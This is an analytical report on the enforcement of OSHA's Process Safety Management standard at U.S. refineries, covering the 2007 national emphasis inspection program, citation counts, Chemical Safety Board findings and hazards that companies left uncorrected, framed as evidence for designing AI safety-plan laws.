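# Enforcing performance-based process safety rules: OSHA's refinery inspections, Chemical Safety Board findings, and what they imply for AI safety plans required by law

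## What process safety rules require and who enforces them

Process safety is the prevention of large fires, explosions and toxic releases at sites that handle hazardous chemicals. The main U.S. rule is the Process Safety Management (PSM) standard, which the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal agency for workplace safety, issued in 1992. It requires refineries, chemical plants and similar sites to write and follow a safety management program for their own equipment. OSHA lists the subjects the program must cover, and the company decides most of its content. Lawmakers have recently begun to place a similar duty on developers of the most capable AI models. The PSM standard's record of more than thirty years is some of the best evidence available on how such a duty works in practice.

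### Why a refinery is not an ordinary workplace

A refinery heats crude oil, separates it and alters it chemically in vessels and pipes that hold flammable material under pressure. The distinctive danger is that this material can escape, even during routine work. In April 2004, a crew at the Giant Industries refinery near Gallup, New Mexico, was removing a faulty pump. Someone had apparently left open the valve that should have isolated it. Gasoline components escaped and ignited, injuring six employees. OSHA's *Petroleum Refinery Process Safety Management National Emphasis Program* (2007), the directive that launched a national round of refinery inspections, describes the accident.

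Companies usually track workplace safety by the injury rate, the number of injuries for a given number of hours worked. This rate is a poor measure of explosion risk. Falls and strains have different causes from explosions, and a corroded pipe injures nobody until it bursts, so a site can have a low injury rate while its equipment deteriorates.

Explosions are also too rare to show up reliably in any one site's figures. OSHA counted 36 fatal or catastrophic chemical releases at refineries between May 1992 and the directive's publication in June 2007, with 52 deaths and 250 injuries. That was more incidents than in the next three industries combined, but only two or three a year across all refineries. A single explosion, at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005, accounted for 15 of the deaths. Most refineries would have had no such release in most years, whatever the condition of their pipes. Regulators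 face the same difficulty in judging their own rules. A National Academies committee concluded in the Transportation Research Board's *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2018) that changes in the risk of rare disasters seldom show in incident data.

### How the PSM standard came about

In 1984 a release of methyl isocyanate from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed more than 2,000 people. OSHA then investigated American producers and users of the chemical. It found that its existing standards dealt mainly with routine exposure and the specifications of certain equipment, and did not specifically address large accidental releases. OSHA recounts this history in the preamble to its final rule, *Process Safety Management of Highly Hazardous Chemicals; Explosives and Blasting Agents* (1992). Where its standards did not cover a hazard, OSHA could cite employers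 only under the "general duty clause", a broad statutory duty to protect workers from recognized serious hazards.

A chemical release at Institute, West Virginia, injured 135 people in August 1985, and OSHA responded with a trial program of special inspections at chemical plants. The program's final report advised against detailed equipment rules, which it said "tend to freeze technology", and recommended "performance-oriented" standards for managing the whole operation. Explosions at a Phillips 66 plant in October 1989 (24 deaths) and an Arco Chemical plant in July 1990 (17 deaths) made the need for a rule more urgent. OSHA proposed its process safety rule that month. In November, Congress passed the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990, which ordered OSHA to issue a chemical process safety standard within a year and listed 14 things the standard had to contain.

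Industry mostly welcomed the proposal. The Chemical Manufacturers Association praised performance-based language for drawing on companies' ingenuity, though Ashland Petroleum admitted that its own staff were split between those who wanted flexibility and those who wanted specifics. The White House Office of Management and Budget, however, called the rule's effectiveness uncertain and suggested that it lapse after five years if accidents did not fall significantly.

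OSHA replied that after five years the standard would cut injuries and illnesses from potentially catastrophic incidents by at least 80 percent. The evidence for this forecast was rather thin. It came partly from companies that had voluntarily set up comprehensive safety programs and partly from a consultant's data on firms committed to long-term programs. An industry consulting group endorsed the 80 percent figure, but only "given effective implementation and compliance". Because these results were weak evidence of how reluctant firms would perform, the forecast depended heavily on enforcement from the beginning.

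### The 14 elements

The standard covers any process that holds at least a threshold quantity of a listed chemical (1,500 pounds of chlorine, for example, or 100 pounds of phosgene) or 10,000 pounds of certain flammable gases and liquids. It exempts some sites, among them retail facilities. The online federal code carries the current text, the eCFR's *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*, and five of its elements matter most for the history of enforcement:

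- **Process safety information** is the written record of the chemicals, the technology and the equipment, including the safe limits for temperature and pressure.
- **Process hazard analysis (PHA)** is a structured team study of what can go wrong, which the employer must update at least every five years and whose recommendations it must resolve "in a timely manner".
- **Operating procedures** are written instructions for every phase of operation, from first startup to emergency shutdown, and the employer must certify each year that they are current.
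- **Mechanical integrity** requires the employer to inspect and test vessels, pipes, pumps, relief devices and alarms, and to correct deficiencies.
- **Management of change** requires a safety review before the employer alters chemicals, technology, equipment or procedures, unless it is swapping a part for one that meets the same design specification.

The remaining nine are employee participation, training, contractors, safety reviews before startup, permits for welding and other "hot work", incident investigation, emergency planning, compliance audits at least every three years, and trade secrets, which employers cannot use as a reason to withhold information from the people who do the safety work. Congress's list also had 14 items, but hot work permits, compliance audits and trade secrets appear only in OSHA's.

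The Office of Management and Budget wanted to let firms use the hazard analysis to decide which other elements they needed. OSHA answered that the statute did not allow this and that the elements depend on one another. For instance, a hazard analysis based on outdated equipment drawings will not reflect the current plant.

Much of the engineering detail is not in the rule itself. Employers must document that their equipment complies with "recognized and generally accepted good engineering practices" (RAGAGEP), and their inspection and testing procedures must follow them too. These practices are mostly codes from industry and professional bodies such as the American Petroleum Institute (API) and the American Society of Mechanical Engineers. Employers choose which to apply and can include internal company standards, according to OSHA's *Process Safety Management for Petroleum Refineries* (2017),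 a guide to common violations. Some of the codes are quite exact. API 570, which covers piping, calls for thickness measurements at least every five years on pipes in the most dangerous service. A flexible federal rule can therefore lead to a precise requirement, but only after someone has established which code governs the equipment.

### Three ways to regulate a relief valve

A pressure relief valve opens when the pressure in a vessel gets too high and lets the contents out by a planned route before the vessel ruptures. A government that wants these valves to work can write its rule in at least three ways.

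A rule could specify the hardware by requiring every vessel of a given type to have a valve of a given size that opens at a given pressure. An inspector can check that with a drawing and a tape measure. But refineries differ and change over time, so one size will be wastefully large on some vessels and dangerously small on others.

The government could instead set the required result, for example that pressure must never exceed a stated limit, and let the company choose the method. This is attractive when inspectors can easily measure the result. But the real test of a relief valve is an emergency that may not come for twenty years, and inspectors would learn too late whether the valve works.

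The PSM standard takes a third approach, setting out what the company must do without specifying a valve size. The company must record the design of its relief system and the reasoning behind it, show that the equipment complies with good engineering practice, study what would happen if its controls failed, inspect and test the valve, and correct deficiencies. It must also review all of this again before any change to the process, such as a higher production rate, that could leave the valve too small.

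Coglianese and Lazer's *Management-Based Regulation* (2003) gives these approaches their usual scholarly names. Management-based rules apply when a firm plans, technology-based rules when it acts, and performance-based rules when its actions produce results. The PSM standard is one of the article's main examples of a management-based rule. Coglianese and Lazer argue that such rules make most sense where firms vary widely and results are hard to measure, and refineries fit both conditions well.

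OSHA nonetheless calls PSM "a performance-based standard". The agency used to divide rules into those that specify equipment and those that leave the employer a choice, and PSM clearly belonged to the second kind. Breger (2024), a law review article, notes that the terms remain unsettled and argues that specification rules are sometimes better. The Transportation Research Board committee, which included Coglianese, described the label as a common mistake. Many of its own members had at first believed that "performance-based" rules of this kind required particular safety outcomes, then learned that they did not. An explosion is therefore not in itself a violation of the PSM standard, and a company may be violating the standard every day even if its valve has never failed.

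Coglianese and Lazer's simple model helps clarify what a regulator must do under a management-based rule. A firm first decides whether to plan, at a cost C. Once it knows what the plan recommends, it decides whether to carry it out, for a net payoff M. If the firm expects M to exceed C, it will plan without being told to, and if M turns out to be positive, it will also carry out the plan. If it expects M to be less than C and M turns out to be negative, the government has to use penalties to enforce both planning and implementation. Coglianese and Lazer think this last case is probably the most common.

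Suppose a hazard analysis finds that a relief valve is too small, and that replacing it would cost the company $2 million more than it expects to save through avoided accidents. M is then minus $2 million. If the company considers only money, it will replace the valve only if the penalty for leaving it, multiplied by the chance of getting caught, exceeds $2 million. A company that anticipates this cost also has a reason to keep the finding out of its analysis. For that reason, Coglianese and Lazer hold that the regulator needs access to the firm's planning, the technical skill to judge whether the plan fits the data, and the ability to check that the firm has carried it out.

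### Who enforces the rules

OSHA enforces the PSM standard to protect workers. It does not approve a company's program in advance. In 1992 it also decided not to require employers to report that they held threshold quantities of dangerous chemicals, because other federal laws already required similar reports. Inspectors therefore normally see a program for the first time when they visit, sometimes after an accident.

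In many states, including the refining states of California and Washington, a state agency does this work under a plan that OSHA has approved. These states must adopt standards at least as effective as the federal ones, and they have six months to do so, according to OSHA's booklet for employers, *Process Safety Management*. Some copy the federal text. Virginia adopted an identical PSM rule in June 1992, according to the Virginia Department of Labor and Industry's *Program Directive 12249* (2023). States keep some independence in enforcement. OSHA "strongly encouraged" them to join its 2007 refinery inspections but did not require them to.

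The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) protects people outside the plant through its Risk Management Program (RMP) rule, which dates from 1996. The rule requires firms to analyze hazards, run a program to prevent releases and plan for emergencies. For the most hazardous processes, its prevention requirements largely copy the PSM standard, and the two agencies coordinated their rules so that one management system could satisfy both. EPA and state environmental agencies may inspect without warning to check that a firm has a suitable plan and has followed it. Firms must also file a summary of their plan with EPA, which the PSM standard does not require. In 2007, OSHA used what refineries had reported to EPA to compile its list of refineries to inspect.

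Congress created the Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) in the 1990 Amendments to investigate serious chemical accidents. The board publishes its findings and makes recommendations to companies, regulators and the bodies that write industry codes, but it cannot make rules or fine anyone.

### From inspection to abatement

An OSHA inspection may be part of a planned program or follow a complaint or an accident. At a refinery, inspectors request documents, walk the site and select units to examine closely. If they find a violation, the agency issues a citation, which is a formal allegation. The citation lists the provision involved, the grade of the violation (such as serious, repeated or willful) and the deadline for correcting the hazard, known as abatement. It usually includes a proposed penalty. Under the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970, OSHA has six months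 after a violation occurs to issue the citation.

The employer then has 15 working days to respond. It can accept the citation, negotiate a settlement with the local OSHA office, or contest the allegation, the penalty or the abatement date. If it does none of these, the citation becomes a final order. A contested case goes to the Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission, which is independent of OSHA. An administrative law judge there hears the evidence, and OSHA has the burden of proof. The losing side can ask the commissioners to review the decision and can then go to a federal court of appeals.

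This process is slow, and the abatement period does not begin while an employer contests a citation in good faith. The company with the undersized relief valve can therefore leave it in service until the litigation ends without breaching the abatement order. Once the order is final, an employer that misses the correction date faces a further penalty for each day of delay.

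## Inspection records: what OSHA found in refineries after 2007

For most of the PSM standard's first fifteen years, OSHA seldom looked closely at a refinery's process safety program unless something had already gone wrong. *OSHA's Refinery & Chemical National Emphasis Programs* (Marshall, 2012), a slide presentation by the agency's PSM coordinator, reports that 73 percent of PSM inspections before 2007 began with an accident, a complaint or a referral. OSHA aimed its planned inspections at workplaces with high injury rates, and the CSB concluded in its Texas City investigation that this had drawn attention away from rarer but catastrophic accidents. When an OSHA team arrived at one Wisconsin refinery in August 2007, the manager had not seen an OSHA inspector for ten years, according to *OSHA uncovers slew of refinery violations*, a March 2008 newspaper report reprinted by JOIFF, an industrial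 emergency organization.

On March 23, 2007, two years after the Texas City explosion, the CSB recommended that OSHA run a "national emphasis program" for oil refineries, the agency's term for a planned round of inspections aimed at one industry or hazard. The recommendation, numbered R5, dealt with blowdown drums, which collect the liquid that relief valves discharge and vent the vapor straight into the air. A drum of this kind had overflowed at Texas City. OSHA's directive of June 2007 was much broader. It covered most of the PSM standard, and only 27 of the resulting citations concerned blowdown systems, according to the CSB's *Recommendations Status Change Summary* (2015). The board closed the recommendation as "acceptable" in March 2015 because OSHA had completed the program, not because of any measured change in refinery safety.

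### From open-ended inspections to fixed questions

OSHA's earlier method for a full PSM inspection was "program quality verification", in which inspectors reviewed the company's program broadly and looked for weaknesses anywhere in it. This took a great deal of staff time, and OSHA now wanted to reach every refinery on its list within two years. The 2007 directive therefore gave inspectors lists of specific questions that they had to answer "yes", "no" or "not applicable".

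OSHA published one list, the static list, with the directive and kept it unchanged throughout the program. It opens with questions about throughput, the volume a unit processes. Has throughput changed from the original design rate? If so, did the company carry out a management of change review for every change since May 1992? Did each review check whether the relief system was still adequate? Did the next process hazard analysis consider the relief system again? Does that system comply with the engineering codes the company said it would use? A company whose relief valve had become too small after a production increase could fail on any of these questions.

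Refineries could prepare for the published, static list of questions, so OSHA added a second, "dynamic" list. A company that had prepared only for the static list could still fail the inspection. Headquarters drew the dynamic questions from a confidential master list, planned to change the selection every two to four weeks, and posted each new version on an internal website about a week before it took effect.

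The directive also told inspectors to put implementation ahead of documentation. In OSHA's experience, refineries and large chemical plants had "extensive written documentation" of process safety but did not implement it adequately. Inspectors therefore had to check that employers did what their own documents committed them to do. They worked largely by sampling. They asked for a list of a unit's relief devices, picked five and requested their design records. They drew one pressure vessel at random from the three oldest and another from the three running at the highest pressure, then read each vessel's full history. They also chose five operating staff and reviewed their training records.

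Inspectors examined only a small part of each refinery. The team leader selected one or more units, considering the chemicals involved, the age of the equipment, past incidents and what workers said. Jordan Barab, then OSHA's deputy head, told a Senate hearing in June 2010 that inspectors examined one, two or three units per site because the agency could not inspect a whole refinery. OSHA admitted in the directive that choosing the right unit was difficult, since one recent refinery disaster had occurred in a unit considered among the safer ones. Washington State's inspectors faced the same problem. They cited the Tesoro refinery in Anacortes for 17 serious violations in April 2009, a year before an explosion there killed seven workers. In the hearing record, the U.S. Senate's *Production Over Protections* (2012), Barab and the subcommittee's chair disagree about whether the state had inspected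 the unit that failed.

A "no" answer normally led to a citation if the inspector could also show that the standard applied, a hazard existed, the employer knew of it and employees were exposed to it. The company could avoid the citation by showing that it met the requirement in another way. OSHA also told inspectors to consider citing every provision that applied, though they could group related violations. An undersized relief valve might therefore lead to separate citations for a missing change review, an incomplete hazard analysis and equipment that did not meet the codes, so the number of citations is not a count of separate hazards.

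### Which refineries, and which inspectors

Each local OSHA office listed the refineries in its area and inspected them in random order, although a complaint or an accident could move a refinery up the list. OSHA scheduled 40 percent of the inspections for the first year and 60 percent for the second, to leave time for training. The program took longer than planned. When OSHA reissued the directive in August 2009, it gave the region that includes Texas until the end of fiscal year 2011 because many refineries there still needed an inspection.

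The directive divided inspectors by training and experience:

- **Team leaders** needed experience in chemical industry safety or in leading large inspections, as well as an advanced PSM course.
- **Level 1 members** needed two courses on chemical processing and hazard analysis, and experience from the industry, from accident investigations or from earlier PSM inspections.
- **Level 2 members** needed the two courses and two years as an OSHA inspector, but no chemical industry experience.
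- **Level 3 members** had less training and worked under supervision. They could assess elements such as training, contractors and hot work permits.

Every team had to include a leader and a Level 1 member, but one person could fill both roles, so the minimum was one specialist. At the Wisconsin refinery, several OSHA staff had never been inside a refinery, though the manager thought their "fresh eyes" were useful.

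OSHA's refinery inspection program excluded sites in the agency's Voluntary Protection Programs (VPP), which recognize sites that OSHA has reviewed and judged to have strong safety systems. It also excluded sites in a similar recognition scheme run through OSHA's consultation service. In March 2008 the inspection program targeted 81 refineries and exempted about 60 others, in part because they participated in other OSHA programs. Only about half of the refineries in Texas were targets. The United Steelworkers union, which represents many refinery workers, objected to excluding any refinery.

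The refiners' trade association defended the VPP in *Written Statement of National Petrochemical & Refiners Association* (Drevna, 2010). It argued that VPP sites were not exempt from the refinery program, and that they had to submit yearly process safety evaluations and host an OSHA visit every three years. According to Marshall's slides, VPP sites did not receive planned inspections, but OSHA could still inspect them after an accident, complaint or referral. Since nearly all the refinery inspections were planned, VPP sites were almost entirely exempt in practice.

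Drevna also noted that injury rates at VPP sites were often half those elsewhere, but injury rates are a poor measure of explosion risk. VPP refineries may well have had better process safety than the rest, although the inspection program produced almost no data to check this.

### What the inspectors found

In the first year, inspectors issued 348 PSM citations at 14 refineries, according to OSHA's *Refinery NEP First Year Inspection Results*. For June 2007 through 2013, the CSB reported 1,288 citations, 963 of them under the PSM standard, at 61 refineries under federal jurisdiction. Proposed penalties came to just over $9.3 million. State agencies inspected another 13 refineries and proposed 262 citations and $1.57 million in penalties.

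This works out at about 21 citations per refinery for federal OSHA and 20 for the states. The similarity is some reason to think the results did not come from a few unusually strict federal offices. However, all of these figures count violations that OSHA and the states alleged, and they do not show how many citations survived contests and settlements.

One refinery skews the penalty figures. In March 2010 OSHA proposed $3,042,000 in penalties against the BP-Husky refinery near Toledo, Ohio, for 42 willful and 20 serious violations (Claims Journal, 2010). The inspection was part of the refinery program, so the CSB's total presumably includes it. If so, this refinery accounts for about a third of all the federal penalties, and excluding it lowers the average from about $153,000 across 61 refineries to about $105,000 across the other 60. OSHA inspected BP's Texas City refinery in a separate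 follow-up in 2009, not under the program.

The Toledo case also shows that a company can correct every cited violation and still have the same problems elsewhere. OSHA inspected the refinery in 2006 and settled with BP in 2007. The 2009 inspection found that BP had complied with the settlement. According to Barab's prepared Senate testimony (2010), inspectors then found exactly the same problems in other units.

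Other cases were much smaller. OSHA proposed $88,250 for 13 violations at BTB Refining in Corpus Christi, Texas. Early in the program, inspectors had proposed 45 violations at a refinery in Canton, Ohio, and 11 at one in Port Arthur, Texas. Marshall called compliance "highly uneven", which fits these cases. But his slides do not give the number of citations at each refinery, so readers cannot tell from them whether most refineries had moderate problems or a minority had very serious ones.

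This was the main point in dispute between OSHA and the industry. Barab called the results "deeply troubling" and thought the industry as a whole had failed to learn from accidents. Drevna denied that refineries had a systemic safety problem and objected to condemning all of them for the conduct of a few. He wanted OSHA to concentrate on the worst sites. A published distribution of citations by refinery would have helped settle the question.

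### Making the counts agree

Marshall's slides give an average of 11.2 violations and $76,821 in penalties per inspection, roughly half the averages per refinery, probably because OSHA opened separate inspections for contractors. The directive required OSHA to inspect every contractor working on or next to the selected units. According to *ASSE* (Dittrick 2009), a trade press report of a talk by an agency official, OSHA had carried out 165 inspections under the program by late June 2009. That is about twice the number of refineries on the target list.

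In the same report, the official gave a total of 681 violations and an average of 11.5 per inspection. But 681 violations over 165 inspections is an average of only 4.1, and an average of 11.5 would fit about 59 inspections. OSHA therefore seems to have averaged only the inspections that had produced a citation, leaving out those where inspectors found nothing to cite or the case was still open. Its figures for chemical plants support this reading, since they are explicitly averages "per inspection with citations". Dividing the CSB's final totals by Marshall's averages gives between 115 and 122 inspections with citations, or about two for each refinery.

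Contractors may also explain a mismatch in the early figures. OSHA counted 348 PSM citations at its first 14 refineries, while Nibarger (2010), speaking for the United Steelworkers in *Testimony of Kim Nibarger*, counted 344 in the first 20 inspections. The figures would be consistent if some of those inspections were of contractors and all 20 took place at about 14 refineries.

Marshall's breakdown of PSM citations by element, from March 2012, adds up to 1,017, while the CSB's count is only 963 even though it covers a longer period. Neither source explains the difference. Settlements may have removed some citations, or one count may have included contractors' citations that the other left out. The gap is about 5 percent, too small to affect the overall picture.

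### Were refineries worse than OSHA had thought?

Marshall compared the refinery program's 11.2 violations per inspection with an average of 2.3 in PSM inspections before 2007. The average penalty was $2,950 in the earlier inspections and $76,821 in the refinery program. Taken at face value, the violation averages suggest that OSHA had been missing about four in five violations.

The true gap is probably smaller. The older average appears to cover every industry under the PSM standard, including sites much simpler than a refinery. Inspectors responding to a complaint might also have looked only at the subject of the complaint. And if the average of 2.3 includes inspections that found nothing, the fairer comparison is with the 4.1 violations per inspection in the June 2009 figures, which is less than double the old rate. But 4.1 is too low if some of the 165 cases were still open.

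The comparison is also weak evidence of whether refineries had become more dangerous, because OSHA had changed how it inspected them. It sent trained teams with detailed questions and, by Marshall's estimate, spent about 1,000 hours on each refinery inspection. The average OSHA inspection took 25 hours. Marshall listed better training and the focus on engineering codes among the reasons for what inspectors found. Many of these violations may have existed for years before anyone looked for them.

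OSHA also did not publish a compliance rate. Inspectors recorded an answer to every applicable question, so OSHA could have used their files to calculate the share of questions each refinery passed. But the directive's list of data for local offices to send to headquarters included citations and did not mention "yes" answers. The published results therefore give the number of failures but not the number of checks. Even a pass rate would have covered only the selected units, which team leaders tried to choose from among the more hazardous ones.

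### Engineering failures or paperwork?

Four of the 14 elements account for about 70 percent of the PSM citations in Marshall's breakdown:

| Element | Citations | Share | Example from OSHA's slides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical integrity | 198 | 19.5% | Pipe walls thinner than the limit for retirement |
| Process safety information | 177 | 17.4% | A relief device set to open at 540 pounds per square inch on equipment rated for 480 |
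| Operating procedures | 174 | 17.1% | No emergency procedures for a flare system |
| Process hazard analysis | 168 | 16.5% | No study of how a blowdown release could affect control rooms |
| Management of change | 92 | 9.0% | A temporary weld patch over a hole in a pressure vessel, without a safety review |
| Incident investigation | 68 | 6.7% | No investigation of pump seal failures |
| Five other elements combined | 140 | 13.8% | Audit findings on control room ventilation left unaddressed |

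The single requirement inspectors cited most often, with 71 citations, was to document that equipment complies with good engineering practice. The requirements to correct deficient equipment and to resolve the findings of hazard analyses followed, with 63 and 52 citations. Inspectors also cited 39 failures to establish or follow a change procedure, 38 cases of missing written maintenance procedures and 37 of missing or incorrect piping and instrument diagrams. Another 29 citations were for hazard analyses that neglected "facility siting", which includes the placement of occupied buildings near dangerous equipment. Trailers close to the unit had made the Texas City explosion much deadlier.

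The refiners' association played down the seriousness of these findings. In written answers to the Senate subcommittee, Drevna argued that most citations concerned "lapses in paperwork" and did not address the management systems behind a safety program. He added that inspectors sometimes misunderstood a company's engineering decisions, and that they gave companies already fixing a problem the same citations as companies that had done nothing.

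This objection is partly plausible. A rule that requires companies to plan and keep records will produce citations about plans and records. OSHA's instruction to treat PSM violations as serious in nearly all cases also makes it hard to tell important lapses from minor ones. By June 2009, OSHA had classified 91 percent of the program's violations as serious, willful or repeat, but that figure partly reflects the instruction.

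But the legal wording of a citation can make a physical defect look like a clerical one. Marshall's examples under the requirement to document compliance with engineering codes include relief valves that were too small and trailers within reach of a blast. Missing documents can matter too, because a company's engineers cannot easily tell whether a relief system is still large enough without a record of how it was designed. The union's complaint was nearly the opposite of the industry's. Nibarger said that companies had built systems to document actions "that are argued as compliance", without adopting process safety in substance.

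The published figures do not show what proportion of the citations involved an immediate physical danger, but they do show that missing signatures were not most of what the program found. Companies received 63 citations for failing to correct equipment deficiencies and 52 for failing to resolve hazard findings.

### The letter to refinery managers

In 2009 OSHA tried to extend the program's effect to refineries it had not yet inspected. It wrote to the managers of more than 100 refineries, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *U.S. Labor Departments OSHA issues letters to oil refineries stressing compliance*, a June 2009 news release. The letter, copied to each company's chief executive, listed the most common violations at the first 14 refineries inspected. 18 requirements accounted for more than half of them. OSHA attached summaries of sample citations and warned managers that their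 refinery could be inspected next.

A year later, Barab told the Senate that inspectors were "still finding the same problems in too many facilities". He took this as evidence that refineries were not learning from one another. The types of violation stayed much the same. Five elements made up nearly 80 percent of the PSM violations in the first year and still did in Marshall's 2012 breakdown.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. Inspectors used the same static list of questions throughout the program, so they would tend to find similar types of violation. Refineries could have halved their violations without changing the proportion of each type. The number of citations per site is a better test. The first 14 refineries averaged about 25 PSM citations. If the CSB's total of 963 includes those 14, the remaining 47 averaged about 13.

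That drop could mean that refineries prepared once they knew what inspectors would ask. It could also mean that the early teams cited more aggressively, that the dynamic questions became easier, or that the later total leaves out citations OSHA had withdrawn. The letter went out two years into the program, so it can explain only part of any improvement. The figures do not support a firm conclusion either way, but Barab needed more evidence than he gave for his claim that refineries had ignored the warnings.

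### Shorter inspections for chemical plants

Each refinery inspection took about 1,000 hours, even though OSHA had introduced the question lists partly to save time. The directive had predicted more inspections "with potentially fewer violations" in each. If that figure of 1,000 hours applies to each refinery, the 61 federal sites took as much time as some 2,400 ordinary inspections. In 2009, OSHA's emphasis programs across all industries were finding about three violations per inspection. An agency that judged itself by the number of violations it found would have had little reason to inspect refineries.

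OSHA designed its next program to use fewer resources. In July 2009 it began a trial in parts of New England, the Midwest and Idaho, at chemical plants and other non-refinery sites covered by the PSM standard. It extended the program nationwide in November 2011. Inspectors replaced the static list with a few unpublished questions that changed over time, and applied them to one or more units. OSHA wrote different questions for ammonia refrigeration, for storage and similar sites, and for chemical processing. It also required states to take part and told inspectors to check that companies had corrected PSM violations cited in the previous six years.

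The 173 inspections that had produced citations by the end of the trial averaged 8.4 citations and $31,587 in proposed penalties each. The average number of citations was three-quarters of the refinery program's. About 60 percent of the citations came under the PSM standard, compared with 75 percent at refineries. The same four elements were cited most often and made up 74 percent of the PSM citations.

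These results suggest that a short inspection with well-chosen questions can find a good number of violations, but they do not show that it can replace a long inspection at a refinery. Chemical plants and refrigeration sites differ from refineries, and an inspector with a few questions will probably see less of how the elements work together. The directive gave the example of replacing a single valve, which could affect 11 PSM elements, from training to emergency planning, and it takes time to follow such a change through the whole program.

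OSHA nonetheless brought refineries into the chemical plant program, effective January 1, 2017, and then canceled the separate refinery program.

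## Inspection records: known hazards left uncorrected

The refinery program's 52 citations for unresolved hazard findings are unusual among safety violations. In each case, a team the company had assigned to look for hazards found some, but the company did not resolve them.

### What the rule demands after a hazard study

Paragraph (e)(5) of the PSM standard requires the employer to have a system for promptly addressing the hazard analysis team's findings, to resolve each recommendation "in a timely manner" and to document the resolution. The employer must also write down what it will do, set a schedule, complete the work "as soon as possible" and tell the affected workers. Paragraph (e)(7) requires the employer to keep the record of each resolution for the life of the process. In an interpretation letter, OSHA (2020) confirmed that these duties extend to separate studies of where buildings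 stand in relation to dangerous equipment, and left the method of tracking to the employer.

Paragraph (j)(5) requires employers to correct equipment deficiencies, whoever discovers them. They must do so before further use, or "in a safe and timely manner" if they take the necessary steps to keep the operation safe in the meantime. Under OSHA's 2007 directive, deficiencies included a pipe thinner than its retirement thickness, a leak, an alarm that operators had disabled, and any failure to meet the engineering codes. Running deficient equipment is not automatically a violation; for example, a company may keep a thin pipe in service if it has evaluated the pipe and found it safe to operate.

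Neither paragraph sets a deadline in days. Whether a response is "timely" depends on the hazard and the work involved, so OSHA and a company can agree that a recommendation is five years old and still disagree about whether the response is late.

### From the meeting to closure

OSHA's *Attachment B Citation Summaries*, the samples enclosed with its 2009 letter to refinery managers, describe a relief valve too small to protect a vessel if a fire broke out around it. The hazard analysis team had recommended replacing the valve with one with a larger opening, or insulating the vessel.

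Several people normally handle a recommendation like this. The hazard analysis team, which includes engineers and operators, considers what would happen in a fire. It finds that the liquid would boil, the pressure would rise faster than the valve could relieve it, and the vessel might rupture. The team records this scenario and its recommendation. Managers then accept the recommendation, choose another measure or reject it. If they accept it, they assign an engineer and set a date. The engineer calculates the size of valve needed, checks that the pipes and flare downstream can take the extra flow, and puts the design through a management of change review. Maintenance staff install the valve, often while the unit is shut down. Someone then updates the drawings, tells the operators and closes the item. The next hazard analysis, due within five years, should confirm that the new valve is there.

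Work to correct a known hazard can stall at any point. If managers never assign it an owner or a deadline, it never counts as overdue. One refinery had not documented how it would act on its recommendations, so it had no schedule for doing so. At another, workers and their representatives could not open the electronic system that tracked action items, so they could not press for overdue work to be finished.

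Managers can also defer the job to the next planned shutdown, and then to the one after that. One company set deadlines of three to five years for resolving significant risks, depending on the class of risk, and missed them. OSHA considered the deadlines too long.

A company can also close a hazard finding on paper without correcting the hazard. One refinery's hazard analysis found that refresher training for operators was insufficient and listed the possible consequences as "Operator error, potential fire, explosion and death." The company gave the finding a low risk factor and took no action. It classed poor communication between the control room and outside operators during emergencies as an operating issue unrelated to safety.

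Finally, a company can carry an unfinished recommendation over into its next hazard analysis. At one refinery, the latest analysis listed several recommendations left over from the previous one, including a low-level alarm to stop hot vapor from reaching a storage tank. Marshall described such recommendations as "rolled over". Each new analysis records the hazard again, which can make it look as though the company is managing it.

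### How old the findings were

OSHA reported in its 2017 guide for refineries that in many cases the unresolved recommendations were more than five years old, which is longer than a full hazard analysis cycle. The oldest dated example is a group of 23 findings from 1996 that one refinery had still not resolved when it did an audit in 2002. The findings came from an earlier audit according to OSHA's summary, but from a hazard analysis according to Marshall's slides. Marshall's version seems more likely, since OSHA cited the company for failing to address its hazard analysis team's findings.

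Other companies finished the work just as the inspections began. OSHA launched the program in June 2007. One company resolved items from 2003 that August, and another resolved the recommendations of a 2000 study that November. The prospect of an inspection may have prompted them to act.

Some of the delays are hard to explain by the difficulty of the work. According to a 2002 study at one refinery, the carbon steel specified for its pipes and equipment was not suitable below minus 20 degrees Fahrenheit, while propane can reach minus 40 at atmospheric pressure. Carbon steel can become brittle at that temperature. The recommended action was to review the specification, which is mostly desk work, but the company had not finished the review by November 2007.

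Several refineries had studied whether their buildings could withstand an explosion and then left the buildings as they were. One had not acted on analyses from 1997 and 2005 that both identified exposed buildings, including a control room. Another had not protected an office building, four control rooms, a contractor garage and a locker room. Marshall wrote that companies "periodically do new studies without resolving issues". A new study costs far less than a blast-resistant control room, and managers can point to it as evidence that they are working on the problem.

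However, cost cannot explain every uncorrected hazard. Marshall found that many unresolved recommendations needed little investment, and called them "low hanging fruit". One was to fit car seals (simple tags or cables that show whether anyone has moved a valve) to the valves that can cut a relief device off from its vessel. The 2017 guide gives another example, removing a disused two-inch pipe that had carried hazardous material.

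These cheap items do not fit Coglianese and Lazer's model very well, because in that model companies skip work that costs more than it saves. That may describe the blast-resistant control room, but a company that fails to seal a valve has more likely lost track of the job or never assigned it. Routine inspections may be enough to get a forgotten valve sealed, while a company that has decided against an expensive repair will probably change its mind only if the expected penalty is large.

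### Equipment that stayed in service

Inspectors cited relief devices most often for uncorrected deficiencies, followed by piping, pressure vessels and alarms. The 2017 guide describes a refinery that clamped a leaking pipe elbow carrying waste hydrogen sulfide, a highly toxic gas. The clamp did not fix the problem, but the refinery kept using the elbow. Another refinery had hydrogen sulfide monitors with bad sensors and loose wiring, and it had no system for tracking repairs. Staff there took a week or longer to complete some work orders marked "fix today" or "ASAP".

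One early citation was for a blowdown drum, the type of equipment that overflowed at Texas City. The company kept using a drum that was too small. In late 2004, it had also shut off the quench water, which cools hot material entering the drum, and had put no other protection in place.

Some of the 63 citations for uncorrected equipment were for conditions that an inspector could have noticed on a walk through the unit, such as broken flange bolts or a pressure gauge stuck at its maximum, rather than defects the company had already recorded. OSHA needs to show only that the employer could, with reasonable diligence, have known of a condition. The 52 citations for unresolved hazard findings are therefore better evidence of what companies knew.

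### What the counts can support

The two groups of citations appear to overlap. OSHA's summaries describe undersized relief valves in nearly the same words under both provisions, and the entries apparently refer to the same valves. But a single citation can cover many recommendations, and one entry lists a dozen.

OSHA also did not report how many recommendations refineries had made or how many they had resolved. A large refinery's hazard analyses can produce hundreds of recommendations, and a company that resolved 95 percent of them on time could still receive a citation for the rest.

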